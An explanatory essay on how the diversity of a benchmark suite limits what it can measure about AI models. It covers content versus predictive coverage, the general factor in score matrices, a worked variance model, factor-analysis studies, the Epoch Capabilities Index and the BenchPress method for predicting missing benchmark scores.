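# How the diversity of a benchmark suite limits what it measures, with mathematics-only and coding-only suites as examples

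## What a benchmark suite measures and what coverage means

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare training methods, and customers and governments read them as evidence of what a model can do. Most people who use these scores care about a broader ability that they hope the test questions indicate, such as reasoning or writing working software, rather than the questions themselves.

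A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks whose scores are reported together, or combined into one number, to support a claim about a model. Some suites include many subjects, while others contain only mathematics problems or only programming tasks. Researchers disagree about how broad a conclusion such a narrow suite can support, partly because they use the word "coverage" for two different things.

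### Benchmarks and the score matrix

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods and takes to represent some task or ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, as an example. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. GSM8K is meant to represent the ability to do "multi-step mathematical reasoning", but the claim that it does so is an interpretation that someone has to defend.

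Researchers created benchmark suites to measure something broader than a single skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) draws a parallel with psychometrics, the science of mental testing: AI researchers, like psychologists before them, adopted broad batteries of tests in the hope of capturing a more general ability. Some organisations also merge many benchmarks into one figure, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

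A score matrix is a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each filled cell. Here is an invented one, with scores in per cent:

| | Competition mathematics | Coding | Biology exam | Laboratory protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 40 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 55 |

The biology exam consists of textbook questions. In the protocols benchmark, models read descriptions of experiments that went wrong and identify the cause. Real score matrices are larger, and many of their cells are empty because nobody runs every benchmark on every model. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) assembled a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from public sources, and only 23.3% of its cells contain a score.

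### Correlation and principal components

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two columns rise and fall together. It is +1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 when a high score in one column gives no hint about the other. In the invented table, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.99, and so do mathematics and the biology exam. Mathematics and protocols correlate at only 0.63, because Model 2 does better than Model 3 on protocols while trailing it everywhere else. (With four models such figures would be worth little in practice. They serve here to show the arithmetic.)

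Correlations compare two columns at a time, while principal component analysis summarises all of them at once. The analyst first puts every column on the same scale, so that a benchmark with a wide range of scores does not dominate, and then finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most, called the first principal component. In the invented table, this component gives nearly equal weight to mathematics, coding and the biology exam, and somewhat less to protocols. It accounts for about 86% of the variation. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, about 14% of the total here, and mostly contrasts protocols with the biology exam. Two numbers per model are therefore enough to reconstruct all sixteen scores to within a point or two. The effective rank of the matrix is the number of dimensions needed for a good reconstruction, in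 this case two.

When one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks, researchers call it the general factor. The idea comes from Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to language models and defines their general factor as the first principal component of the standardised score matrix. He also repeats a warning from the psychological literature that a first principal component is a statistical regularity, and that it is a separate hypothesis that a single capacity inside the test-takers produces it. Psychologists have argued about that hypothesis for a century.

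### The capability space depends on the claim

A claim about a model covers more than the questions in the test. The capability space is the whole range of tasks or abilities that the claim is meant to cover, and it depends on the claim's wording. "Good at competition mathematics" covers a fairly narrow space, made up of contest problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. "Able to do office work" covers a much broader one that includes drafting letters, repairing a spreadsheet and noticing that two meetings clash. "Able to help in a biology laboratory" includes recalling facts, planning an experiment, reading an image of a gel and working out why a procedure failed, sometimes from a poor description. These spaces overlap in places (diluting a reagent requires arithmetic), but a suite that samples one of them well may test very little of another.

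A short label such as "coding" can cover several spaces. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that finds test questions relevant to a stated use. Changing a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, a less common language, sharply reduced the number of available examples. Existing coding benchmarks may cover the relevant space decently for a company that writes Python, but they offer much less to a company that writes Go, even though both want a model that is good at coding.

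Someone has to define the limits of what a suite is meant to measure before anyone can judge whether the suite covers it. Psychologists do this by analysing a job or a curriculum, and published lists of capabilities offer another starting point. Benchmark designers often leave these limits vague. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined the ability under test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They advise designers to state the scope of the ability and name the parts the benchmark leaves out.

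### Content coverage and predictive coverage

Content coverage is the share of the capability space from which the suite contains tasks. An analyst can judge it by reading the questions. Suppose the analyst divides laboratory help into five parts: factual knowledge, planning, image reading, troubleshooting and data analysis. A suite made of the biology exam and the protocols benchmark then covers two of the five, and a mathematics-only suite covers none, or perhaps a small portion of data analysis. The fraction is a judgement because it depends on how the analyst divided the space and on whether all the parts matter equally.

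Predictive coverage is how accurately a suite's scores predict scores on benchmarks that were not run. For example, an analyst can fit a straight line from the mathematics column to each of the biology columns. The line for the biology exam comes within 3 points of every model's score, but the line for protocols is off by 13 points for Model 2 and 8 for Model 3. A mathematics-only suite therefore has excellent predictive coverage of the biology exam and poor predictive coverage of protocols, although its content coverage of both is zero. Checking this requires models that have already taken all three tests, so nobody can check predictive coverage for an ability that no benchmark measures yet.

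In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) drew this distinction between content validity and predictive validity. A tester establishes content validity by defining a universe of items and sampling from it, and predictive validity by showing that scores correlate with an outcome of interest. In their example, an employer gives applicants a test with wooden blocks only because the score may predict performance at work. They held that one test can stand in for another altogether only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own. In the invented table, mathematics and the biology exam come close to meeting this condition, but mathematics and protocols do not.

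Diversity is how far the benchmarks in a suite differ in what they require. An analyst can likewise judge it in two ways, by the content of the tests or by how differently they rank models, and the two judgements may conflict. Mathematics and the biology exam have very different content but rank the four models in the same order. The biology exam and the protocols benchmark share a subject but correlate at only 0.52, the lowest figure in the table. Someone who wanted a varied suite and looked only at subject labels would keep mathematics and the biology exam instead of the less correlated pair.

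### Two meanings of "general capability"

People who call a model generally capable may mean that it ranks high on the general factor or that it is competent in every domain on some list. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities. Much writing about AI uses the phrase to mean competence across a list of domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems that act on their own, describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with five levels of generality. Level 2 is mastery of a closely related group of tasks, such as board games, and level 5 is the full range of human cognitive tasks.

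Neither meaning implies the other. If we subtracted 30 points from every protocols score in the invented table, the column would read 0, 25, 10 and 25. The correlations and the general factor would not change, because they depend on differences between models, not on the level of the scores. But no model in the table could then reliably diagnose a failed experiment. Conversely, a group of models that all scored between 90 and 95 on everything, with small, patternless differences, would show no general factor even though they were all broadly competent.

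Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that a general factor is a feature of a population and does not measure how general any individual is. They also show a problem with the list sense, using an example in which two agents attempt six tasks and both average 0.625. One gets at least part of every task right, while the other fails two tasks completely, so the even scorer appears more general. But each task consists of four items, and regrouping these by subject and difficulty shows that the agent that failed two tasks is consistently good on easy items and gets sharply worse as they get harder. The even scorer gets every item in one subject wrong, which the original division into six tasks had hidden. Whether a model is competent "in every domain" therefore depends on how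 the domains are chosen.

### Construct validity and failure by omission

A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety in a person or mathematical reasoning in a model. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, a mathematics score can be good evidence that a model does well in contests but poor evidence that it can help a chemist.

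Correlations provide part of the evidence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates this with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. The two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz. Otherwise the scores give no reason to infer a mathematical ability distinct from a general skill at benchmarks. The invented table would fail that check because its mathematics column correlates equally well with coding and the biology exam.

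Messick named two ways a test can go wrong. It may measure things it should not, as when hard reading passages lower the scores of people who know the subject. It may also leave out part of what it is meant to measure. He called this construct under-representation, where an assessment is "too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The AIME, an American competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME questions therefore leaves out arithmetic with large numbers, which Bean and colleagues describe as a weak spot of language models, and a model could score well despite that weakness.

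Omission is hard to notice because the scores can look normal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, notes that a benchmark can return consistent results and still under-cover its target. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the score more precise but doesn't cover what is missing. Messick wanted tasks to represent all the important parts of the domain. He also accepted that the justification for generalizing a score beyond the tested tasks depends on how strongly those tasks correlate with others in the domain. His account therefore includes both kinds of coverage, and he did not think a correlation coefficient alone could settle whether a test was valid.

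### Two views of a narrow suite

One view holds that a suite provides evidence only about the kinds of task it contains, so content coverage is what matters. Raji and colleagues argue along these lines against presenting any finite dataset as a measure of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has an arbitrary assortment of rooms, including one devoted to carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. On this view, mathematics problems test only mathematics, and a developer who wants to make a claim about biology has to run biology tests.

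The other view is that a suite should be judged by its predictive coverage, because scores on different benchmarks are so closely correlated that a few can be used to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two numbers per model largely determine its scores across their matrix, and that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A suite may therefore provide a good deal of information about a domain even if it contains no questions from that domain. They caution that being able to predict a benchmark's score today does not make the benchmark unnecessary, since running it can still show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data.

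## The case for diverse benchmarks

The strongest version of the argument that a suite covers only the kinds of task it contains accepts that scores on different benchmarks rise together. A model's biology score depends partly on things that help it on every test, such as its size, the amount of text it learned from and its skill at long chains of reasoning. It also depends on things that matter only for biology, such as whether its training data included laboratory protocols or whether its developer hired biologists to write and correct examples. A mathematics score reflects the general causes but not the ones specific to biology, so a developer could double its spending on biology data without changing the mathematics score.

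More mathematics problems would not change this. Tests in law, coding and history would help somewhat, because a model that does well in all of them probably owes its results to general strength rather than to special preparation in one subject. But even with a hundred such tests, only biology tasks would show how well the developer prepared the model for biology.

### A worked model

How much this matters depends on the relative size of the two groups of causes, and a simple equation makes the relationship exact. Suppose that an AI model's score in each domain is the sum of a general part and a part that belongs to that domain alone:

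score in domain *i* = 0.8 × *G* + 0.6 × *Sᵢ*

Here *G* is the AI model's position on the general factor, and *Sᵢ* is its domain-specific component, meaning whatever makes it better or worse in that domain than *G* alone would suggest. These quantities are all independent, and each has a variance of 1 across AI models (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The variance of each score is then 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the general factor accounts for 64% of the variance between AI models in any one domain, and the domain-specific component accounts for the other 36%. Scores in two domains have only *G* in common, so their correlation *r* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

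Now suppose an analyst wants to predict biology scores from the scores in *k* other domains. The *k* domains are interchangeable here, so the best prediction gives them equal weight, and the analyst can simply use their average. Averaging leaves the general part intact but lets the separate components partly cancel out, which gives the average a variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. The average and the biology score still have only *G* in common, so their covariance is *r*. The share of the variance in biology that the average explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, and the variance of biology is 1:

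explained share = *r*² / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *k r*² / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

The table gives the results for *r* = 0.64. For illustration, the last column assumes that biology scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so an analyst who knew nothing about an AI model and guessed the average would typically be off by 10 points.

| What the suite contains | Share of biology variance explained | Typical error in points |
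|---|---|---|
| One other domain | 0.41 | 7.7 |
| Two other domains | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| Five other domains | 0.58 | 6.5 |
| Ten other domains | 0.61 | 6.3 |
| Any number of other domains | below 0.64 | above 6.0 |
| Five noise-free benchmarks from one other domain | 0.41 | 7.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few additional domains. As more are added, the estimate of *G* improves and the explained share approaches 0.64 but never exceeds it. The remaining 0.36 is biology's own component, which only a biology benchmark can measure.

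Without noise, five benchmarks from a single domain would all give the same score, so they would be no better than one. Real benchmarks contain noise, such as luck with a small set of questions, so five mathematics benchmarks would predict biology somewhat better than one. But they could never do better than 0.41, while five varied benchmarks reach 0.58 without including any biology questions.

With an explained share of 0.41, the AI model that is better at mathematics is worse at biology in about 28 of every 100 pairs, if the scores follow a bell curve. Even perfect knowledge of *G* would leave about 20 of every 100 comparisons wrong.

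The errors are largest for specialists. If an AI model has an average *G* but a biology component two standard deviations above the mean, its biology score is 1.2 standard deviations above average, roughly in the top eighth. An analyst who saw only its results outside biology would expect an average score. Epoch AI warns of a similar limit in its FAQ on the Epoch Capabilities Index, saying that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their domain.

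### Abilities that produce no factor

The worked model takes *G* and the separate components as given, but in practice researchers have to infer them from a score matrix. Many use factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis and represents each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a remainder specific to that test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes how the method carries over from psychology, with benchmark tasks replacing test questions and language models replacing the people who answer them.

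The ADeLe team, which includes Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo, doubts that factor analysis carries over well from psychology to AI. They have an alternative to promote, since ADeLe is their own method for rating test questions by the abilities each one demands. In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), they argue that factor analysis requires a stable population of test-takers and a diverse set of tests. Psychologists have both, because the structure of human abilities changes little over time and they spent decades building tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence. The team argues that AI evaluation has neither, because developers keep releasing systems with new capabilities and the available benchmarks cover only part of what those systems might do.

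The population matters because factors come from differences between test-takers. Suppose we add a column to the invented table for following a one-sentence instruction in English, and all four models score 100. The column has no variance, so its correlation with any other column is undefined (the formula would divide by zero). Factor analysis would find no instruction-following factor, even though a model without that ability could not understand the questions and would fail every other test in the table. A column for operating a laboratory robot, on which all four models score 0, would also produce no factor. A robot-operation factor would start to appear once some models acquired the ability, and would fade once they all had it.

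A narrow range of question difficulty can have the same effect. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that researchers can miss an important ability because the test questions did not vary enough in difficulty to separate the test-takers.

Checking predictive coverage on existing AI models can therefore be misleading. If no developer has yet done anything special about biology, the biology component in the worked model is the same for everyone. Biology scores then depend only on *G*, and a large varied suite with no biology in it would predict them almost perfectly. If one developer later trains a model on laboratory data and raises its biology component by 2, its biology score rises by 1.2 (0.6 × 2), but its scores on the suite stay the same. The prediction fails for the model that matters most to someone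 worried about biological capability. Zhou and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers would need to reconsider every year any results that depend on variation within a population, as new generations of models appear.

The ADeLe team supports the case for diverse benchmarks with the conflicting results of earlier studies. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, David Ilić found one later the same year, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found two components. The team attributes the disagreement mainly to changing populations of models and to benchmark sets without enough coverage or diversity. It criticizes Epoch's analysis for using mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

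I would not put too much weight on the disagreement itself.

Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another (at between 0.22 and 0.51), which is compatible with a general factor above them. Different rules for choosing the number of factors can also give different numbers. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included, and that their own tasks may have missed creative work such as writing poetry or novels.

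The criticism of Epoch is only partly right. Epoch lists the benchmarks with the largest weights in each of its two components, eighteen in total. Three test mathematics, and others test programming, operating a computer, playing games or understanding video. Several more could loosely be called "reasoning" benchmarks, but the set is more varied than the criticism suggests. It does lack benchmarks devoted to biology, medicine or law.

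The team also sees a contradiction between the claim that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and the observation that their abilities are "jagged", meaning they do well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. An earlier version of the team's main paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives the example of systems that solve very challenging college-level mathematics problems but struggle with some basic arithmetic. However, it follows from the team's own point about shared abilities that both can be true. If every model is strong on the hard problems and weak at arithmetic, this unevenness doesn't add to the differences between models, and a single factor can still account for those differences.

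### How designers choose their tests

The ADeLe team's second condition, diverse tests, depends on how benchmark designers pick their tasks. Raji and colleagues examined two benchmarks that many researchers treated as measures of general ability: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. They argue that if these benchmarks tested general abilities, the designers would have chosen the tasks systematically or with reference to a theory of the ability. They found that the tasks looked more like "samples of convenience".

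GLUE's designers stressed the diversity of its tasks. They collected about 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues counted two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference in the final suite. GLUE neglected pragmatics (how context affects what a speaker means) and the proper handling of negation. Its successor, SuperGLUE, added question answering and a task on working out which words refer to the same thing, but also consisted of English text.

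When ImageNet was created, it had 20 times as many categories as the most popular image benchmarks, which helped give it a reputation for generality. But its designers took the categories from twelve branches of an existing English word database, and 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India. More photographs from the same sources would have made ImageNet larger without making it much more diverse, just as a sixth mathematics benchmark adds little to a suite that already has five.

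Developers nevertheless used such scores to support broad claims. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about general AI from eight language tasks, and they don't think a more varied benchmark would justify such conclusions either. They want benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated scope and context, alongside other methods such as audits, systematic sets of test cases and error analysis.

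Their position is therefore stricter than the case for diversity in the worked model, where varied benchmarks do improve predictions about untested domains. But they argue about what a score means and do not estimate how badly GLUE scores would have predicted performance elsewhere. Someone could agree that GLUE does not represent language understanding and still find, by measuring correlations between scores, that it ranks systems correctly on most other language tasks.

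### The size of the domain-specific component

The 0.36 in the worked model is an assumption, and how much diversity matters depends heavily on it. Other domains, however many are tested, always leave at least 1 − *r* of the variance in biology unexplained. If *r* were 0.9, a single mathematics benchmark would explain 81% of that variance and five varied domains would explain 88%, so a biology benchmark would add fairly little. If *r* were 0.3, five domains would explain only 20%.

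Correlations published by Epoch AI allow a rough check of the worked model. Epoch sorted the benchmarks in its database into categories and found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same one. (A later sentence on the same page reverses the two figures, apparently by mistake.) The 0.68 is close to the worked model's 0.64. However, the worked model leaves out the disagreement between benchmarks in the same category, which don't correlate perfectly because each has its own question format, scoring rule and some noise.

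If these medians are used as the correlations in a slightly larger model, the variance of a typical benchmark splits into three parts. About 0.68 is general, 0.11 belongs to the domain (0.79 − 0.68), and 0.21 belongs to the individual benchmark. The domain-specific component is then less than a third of the size assumed above. A single existing biology benchmark would explain 62% of the variance in a new one, as much as five benchmarks from five other domains would. All six together would explain 70%, so adding a biology benchmark to a varied suite would bring a modest improvement, much smaller than the one in the worked model.

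This estimate could be too high or too low. Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for biology. The benchmarks in "other" may have little in common, which would make the domain-specific part look too small. Some of the correlations may be based on as few as five models, and correlations tend to be higher when the models compared were released many years apart.

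A high correlation between benchmarks also has two possible explanations: language models may have little domain-specific ability to measure, or the benchmarks may all measure the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across ten widely used benchmarks and 156 language models. The paper attributes this to a limitation of current evaluation, in which many benchmarks measure the same thing, and argues for tests of a different kind. More data from the same ten benchmarks could not show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to add tests that differ from them and see how much of the variance the single factor still explains.

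Psychologists separate the parts with a bifactor model, which combines a general factor with a further factor for each group of related tests. Zhou and colleagues note that most advanced statistical models of this kind are not yet used in AI evaluation. One step in this direction is *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which applied confirmatory factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to try to separate real differences in capability from artefacts of the evaluation. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the structure in advance and tests how well it fits.

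The component probably also differs in size between domains. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) describes estimates of one general trait and a separate trait for each subject. Most subject traits were close to the general one, but a smaller number differed substantially. A suite from other domains may predict scores in the subjects close to the general trait nearly as well as a dedicated test would, but it would miss a good deal of what a dedicated test would measure in the others.

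The worked model assumes that the components of different domains are unrelated, but biology and chemistry may well share a component, since both draw on knowledge of laboratory methods. If so, a chemistry benchmark could measure some of the biology ability that the general factor does not capture, and a suite would not need a separate test for every subject. Whether mathematics and biology also share a component beyond the general factor is an empirical question.

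## The case that a few benchmarks are enough

Spearman concluded that if his general factor drives the scores on every test, it matters little which tests an examiner uses to measure it. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". Two examiners who each average a good number of varied tests will rank people in much the same order, even if they have no test in common.

The worked model above shows how quickly this happens. Suppose two analysts each average the scores from *k* domains, with no domain in common, and any two domains correlate at *r*. The two averages then have a correlation of

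*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

For *r* = 0.64, this gives 0.64 when each analyst uses one domain, 0.90 when each uses five and 0.95 when each uses ten. If one analyst tested law, history, coding, geography and music and the other tested five sciences, they would still agree about most of the ranking.

The principle assumes varied tests and concerns only the general factor. People who think a few benchmarks are enough must therefore also argue that the domain-specific components are small in language models. Their evidence comes from factor studies and from attempts to predict missing scores.

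### Early factor studies

The first evidence that a few benchmarks are enough was mixed. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public evaluation suite. Task scores had an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. They still suggested that designers could streamline benchmarks by concentrating on tasks that measure each broad ability. On their results, a small suite could work if it covered all three abilities.

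One of their findings is evidence against a single dimension of ability. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), so some changes to a model may improve one ability while harming another.

Larger samples gave more support to a single factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) studied 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, on 12 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that one factor explained 85% of the variance in that study. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) condensed scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks into a few capability measures per model, then used these to predict performance on selected other tasks.

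The pattern also appears outside English. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested models on eight Danish tasks, including answering questions from the Danish citizenship test, summarizing news and judging the sentiment of tweets. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance. In their factor analysis, a single factor explained 95%, though that figure probably excludes the variance specific to each task. However, the overall Danish score correlated at only about 0.5 with two English-language suites. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 12 and 15 models, but they suggest that a strong factor within one suite may not be the same as the factor in another.

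### Epoch AI's correlations and Capabilities Index

The Epoch AI correlations mentioned earlier also support this view. These rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their exact scores, had a median of 0.73 across all pairs of the 17 benchmarks, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. If subject matter made a large difference, two mathematics benchmarks would correlate far more strongly with each other than with a coding benchmark. In Epoch's data, benchmarks from the same category correlate only somewhat more strongly.

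This agreement motivates the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α_b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0% and 100%, and it equals 50% when capability matches difficulty. A program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

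The fit gave GPT-4o a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts 28% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5. The formula has no term for subject matter, so it makes the same predictions whether the benchmark tests algebra or anatomy.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. Their formula still explains an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures describe how well the formula matches the scores it was fitted to.

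Ho and colleagues ran a more demanding check using time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest for validation. Capability explained 85% of the variance, whereas the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. Spearman's principle implies this result, because a score pooled from many tests should measure the general factor better than one test does. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97% on its own, but only about ten models had both results, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high figures are easy to get with so little data.

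The formula also makes systematic errors. Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and several do worse than it predicts on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which would be of little use if the general index already contained the same information.

### The size of the first component

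Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the index's data and found that the first component captured about half the variance. It gave similar positive weights to the benchmarks that counted most, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, the second was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

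*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a stronger single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76.

| Study | Data | Share of variance on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33%, after division among three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 85% |
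| Holm and colleagues | Eight Danish tasks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Four small blocks with no gaps, from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13 | 78% to 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. When *k* standardised tests have an average correlation of *r*, the first principal component must explain at least (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)/*k* of the variance. This minimum is about 58% for the 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues studied. Their figure of 33% is lower because their method spreads the common variance over three factors. The minimum is also higher for smaller sets of tests, so the first component would explain at least 25% of the variance even for four completely unrelated benchmarks.

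The same formula gives this view less support when applied to Epoch's data. The first component had half the variance, so if the columns were standardised, the average correlation was below 0.5. That is well under the median of 0.73 among the 17 benchmarks with enough models in common. Burnham filled the many gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which may have distorted the figure. Alternatively, widely used benchmarks may agree with one another more than they agree with the rest. In the worked model, tests from five other domains would explain 68% of the variance in an untested one if *r* were 0.73, but only 42% if it were 0.5.

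An unusual kind of test can be almost unrelated to the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* adapted three psychological tests for ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the low correlation could be partly chance, but someone who looked only at the combined score would have missed it.

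### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress method is the most thorough attempt to put this view into practice. They began with the release documents of a few recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, followed up every other model those documents mentioned, and added scores from public leaderboards. The resulting table covers 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells are filled.

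They then merged near-duplicates, such as one model at two reasoning settings, because the method could otherwise copy one row from another and appear accurate. Finally, they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left the matrix described earlier, with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores.

To find the effective rank, they hid some of the known scores, filled the gaps using a standard method with different numbers of dimensions, and measured the error on the hidden scores. Two dimensions gave the lowest error. In a stricter test, they removed the newest 17 models from the training data and predicted each one's hidden scores from older models and some of its own scores. Two dimensions still did best on the transformed scale that BenchPress uses. On the original percentage scale, one, two and three dimensions did about equally well.

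They also looked at small blocks of the matrix in which every model had a score on every benchmark, and found that two components explained 91% to 98% of the variance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a block of six models has at most five dimensions after the analyst subtracts each column's mean, so the best two would capture at least 40% of the variance even in random numbers.

The prediction test is more convincing, but it doesn't show that models differ in only two ways. Estimating a third dimension takes data, and more than three-quarters of the matrix is empty, so including a third dimension could add more error than it removes, even if that dimension is real. Zeng and Papailiopoulos treat rank 2 as a property of the current data and say that a third factor may emerge as the matrix grows.

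BenchPress works in several steps. It first replaces each percentage score *s* with its logit, log(*s* / (100 − *s*)), so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% becomes about 4.6. This stretches the ends of the scale, where scores on very easy or very hard benchmarks bunch together. It then gives every column a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and predicts each standardised score as a sum:

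predicted score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂)

The model offset is how far the model's known scores lie above or below the overall level, and the benchmark offset is the same measure for the benchmark's known scores. The last part corrects for patterns the offsets miss, such as a model doing relatively well on coding benchmarks. Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ to the benchmark.

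To find these values, the program holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and solves for the models' numbers that best match the known scores. It then holds the models' numbers fixed, solves for the benchmarks' numbers, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values makes it less likely to fit noise. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starting points, then undoes the standardisation and the logit to recover a percentage.

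Suppose a benchmark has an average logit of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model has an offset of 0.5 and a correction of 0.2. The other two terms are roughly zero after standardisation, so the predicted logit is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.1, or a score of 75%. Each model has three numbers, its offset and two that determine its correction, although the evidence for rank 2 came from a method without separate offsets.

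With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gave an error of about 10 points, and using only each model's overall strength gave roughly 8. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart and at least one of those scores was hidden, BenchPress ranked the two models correctly 92.1% of the time.

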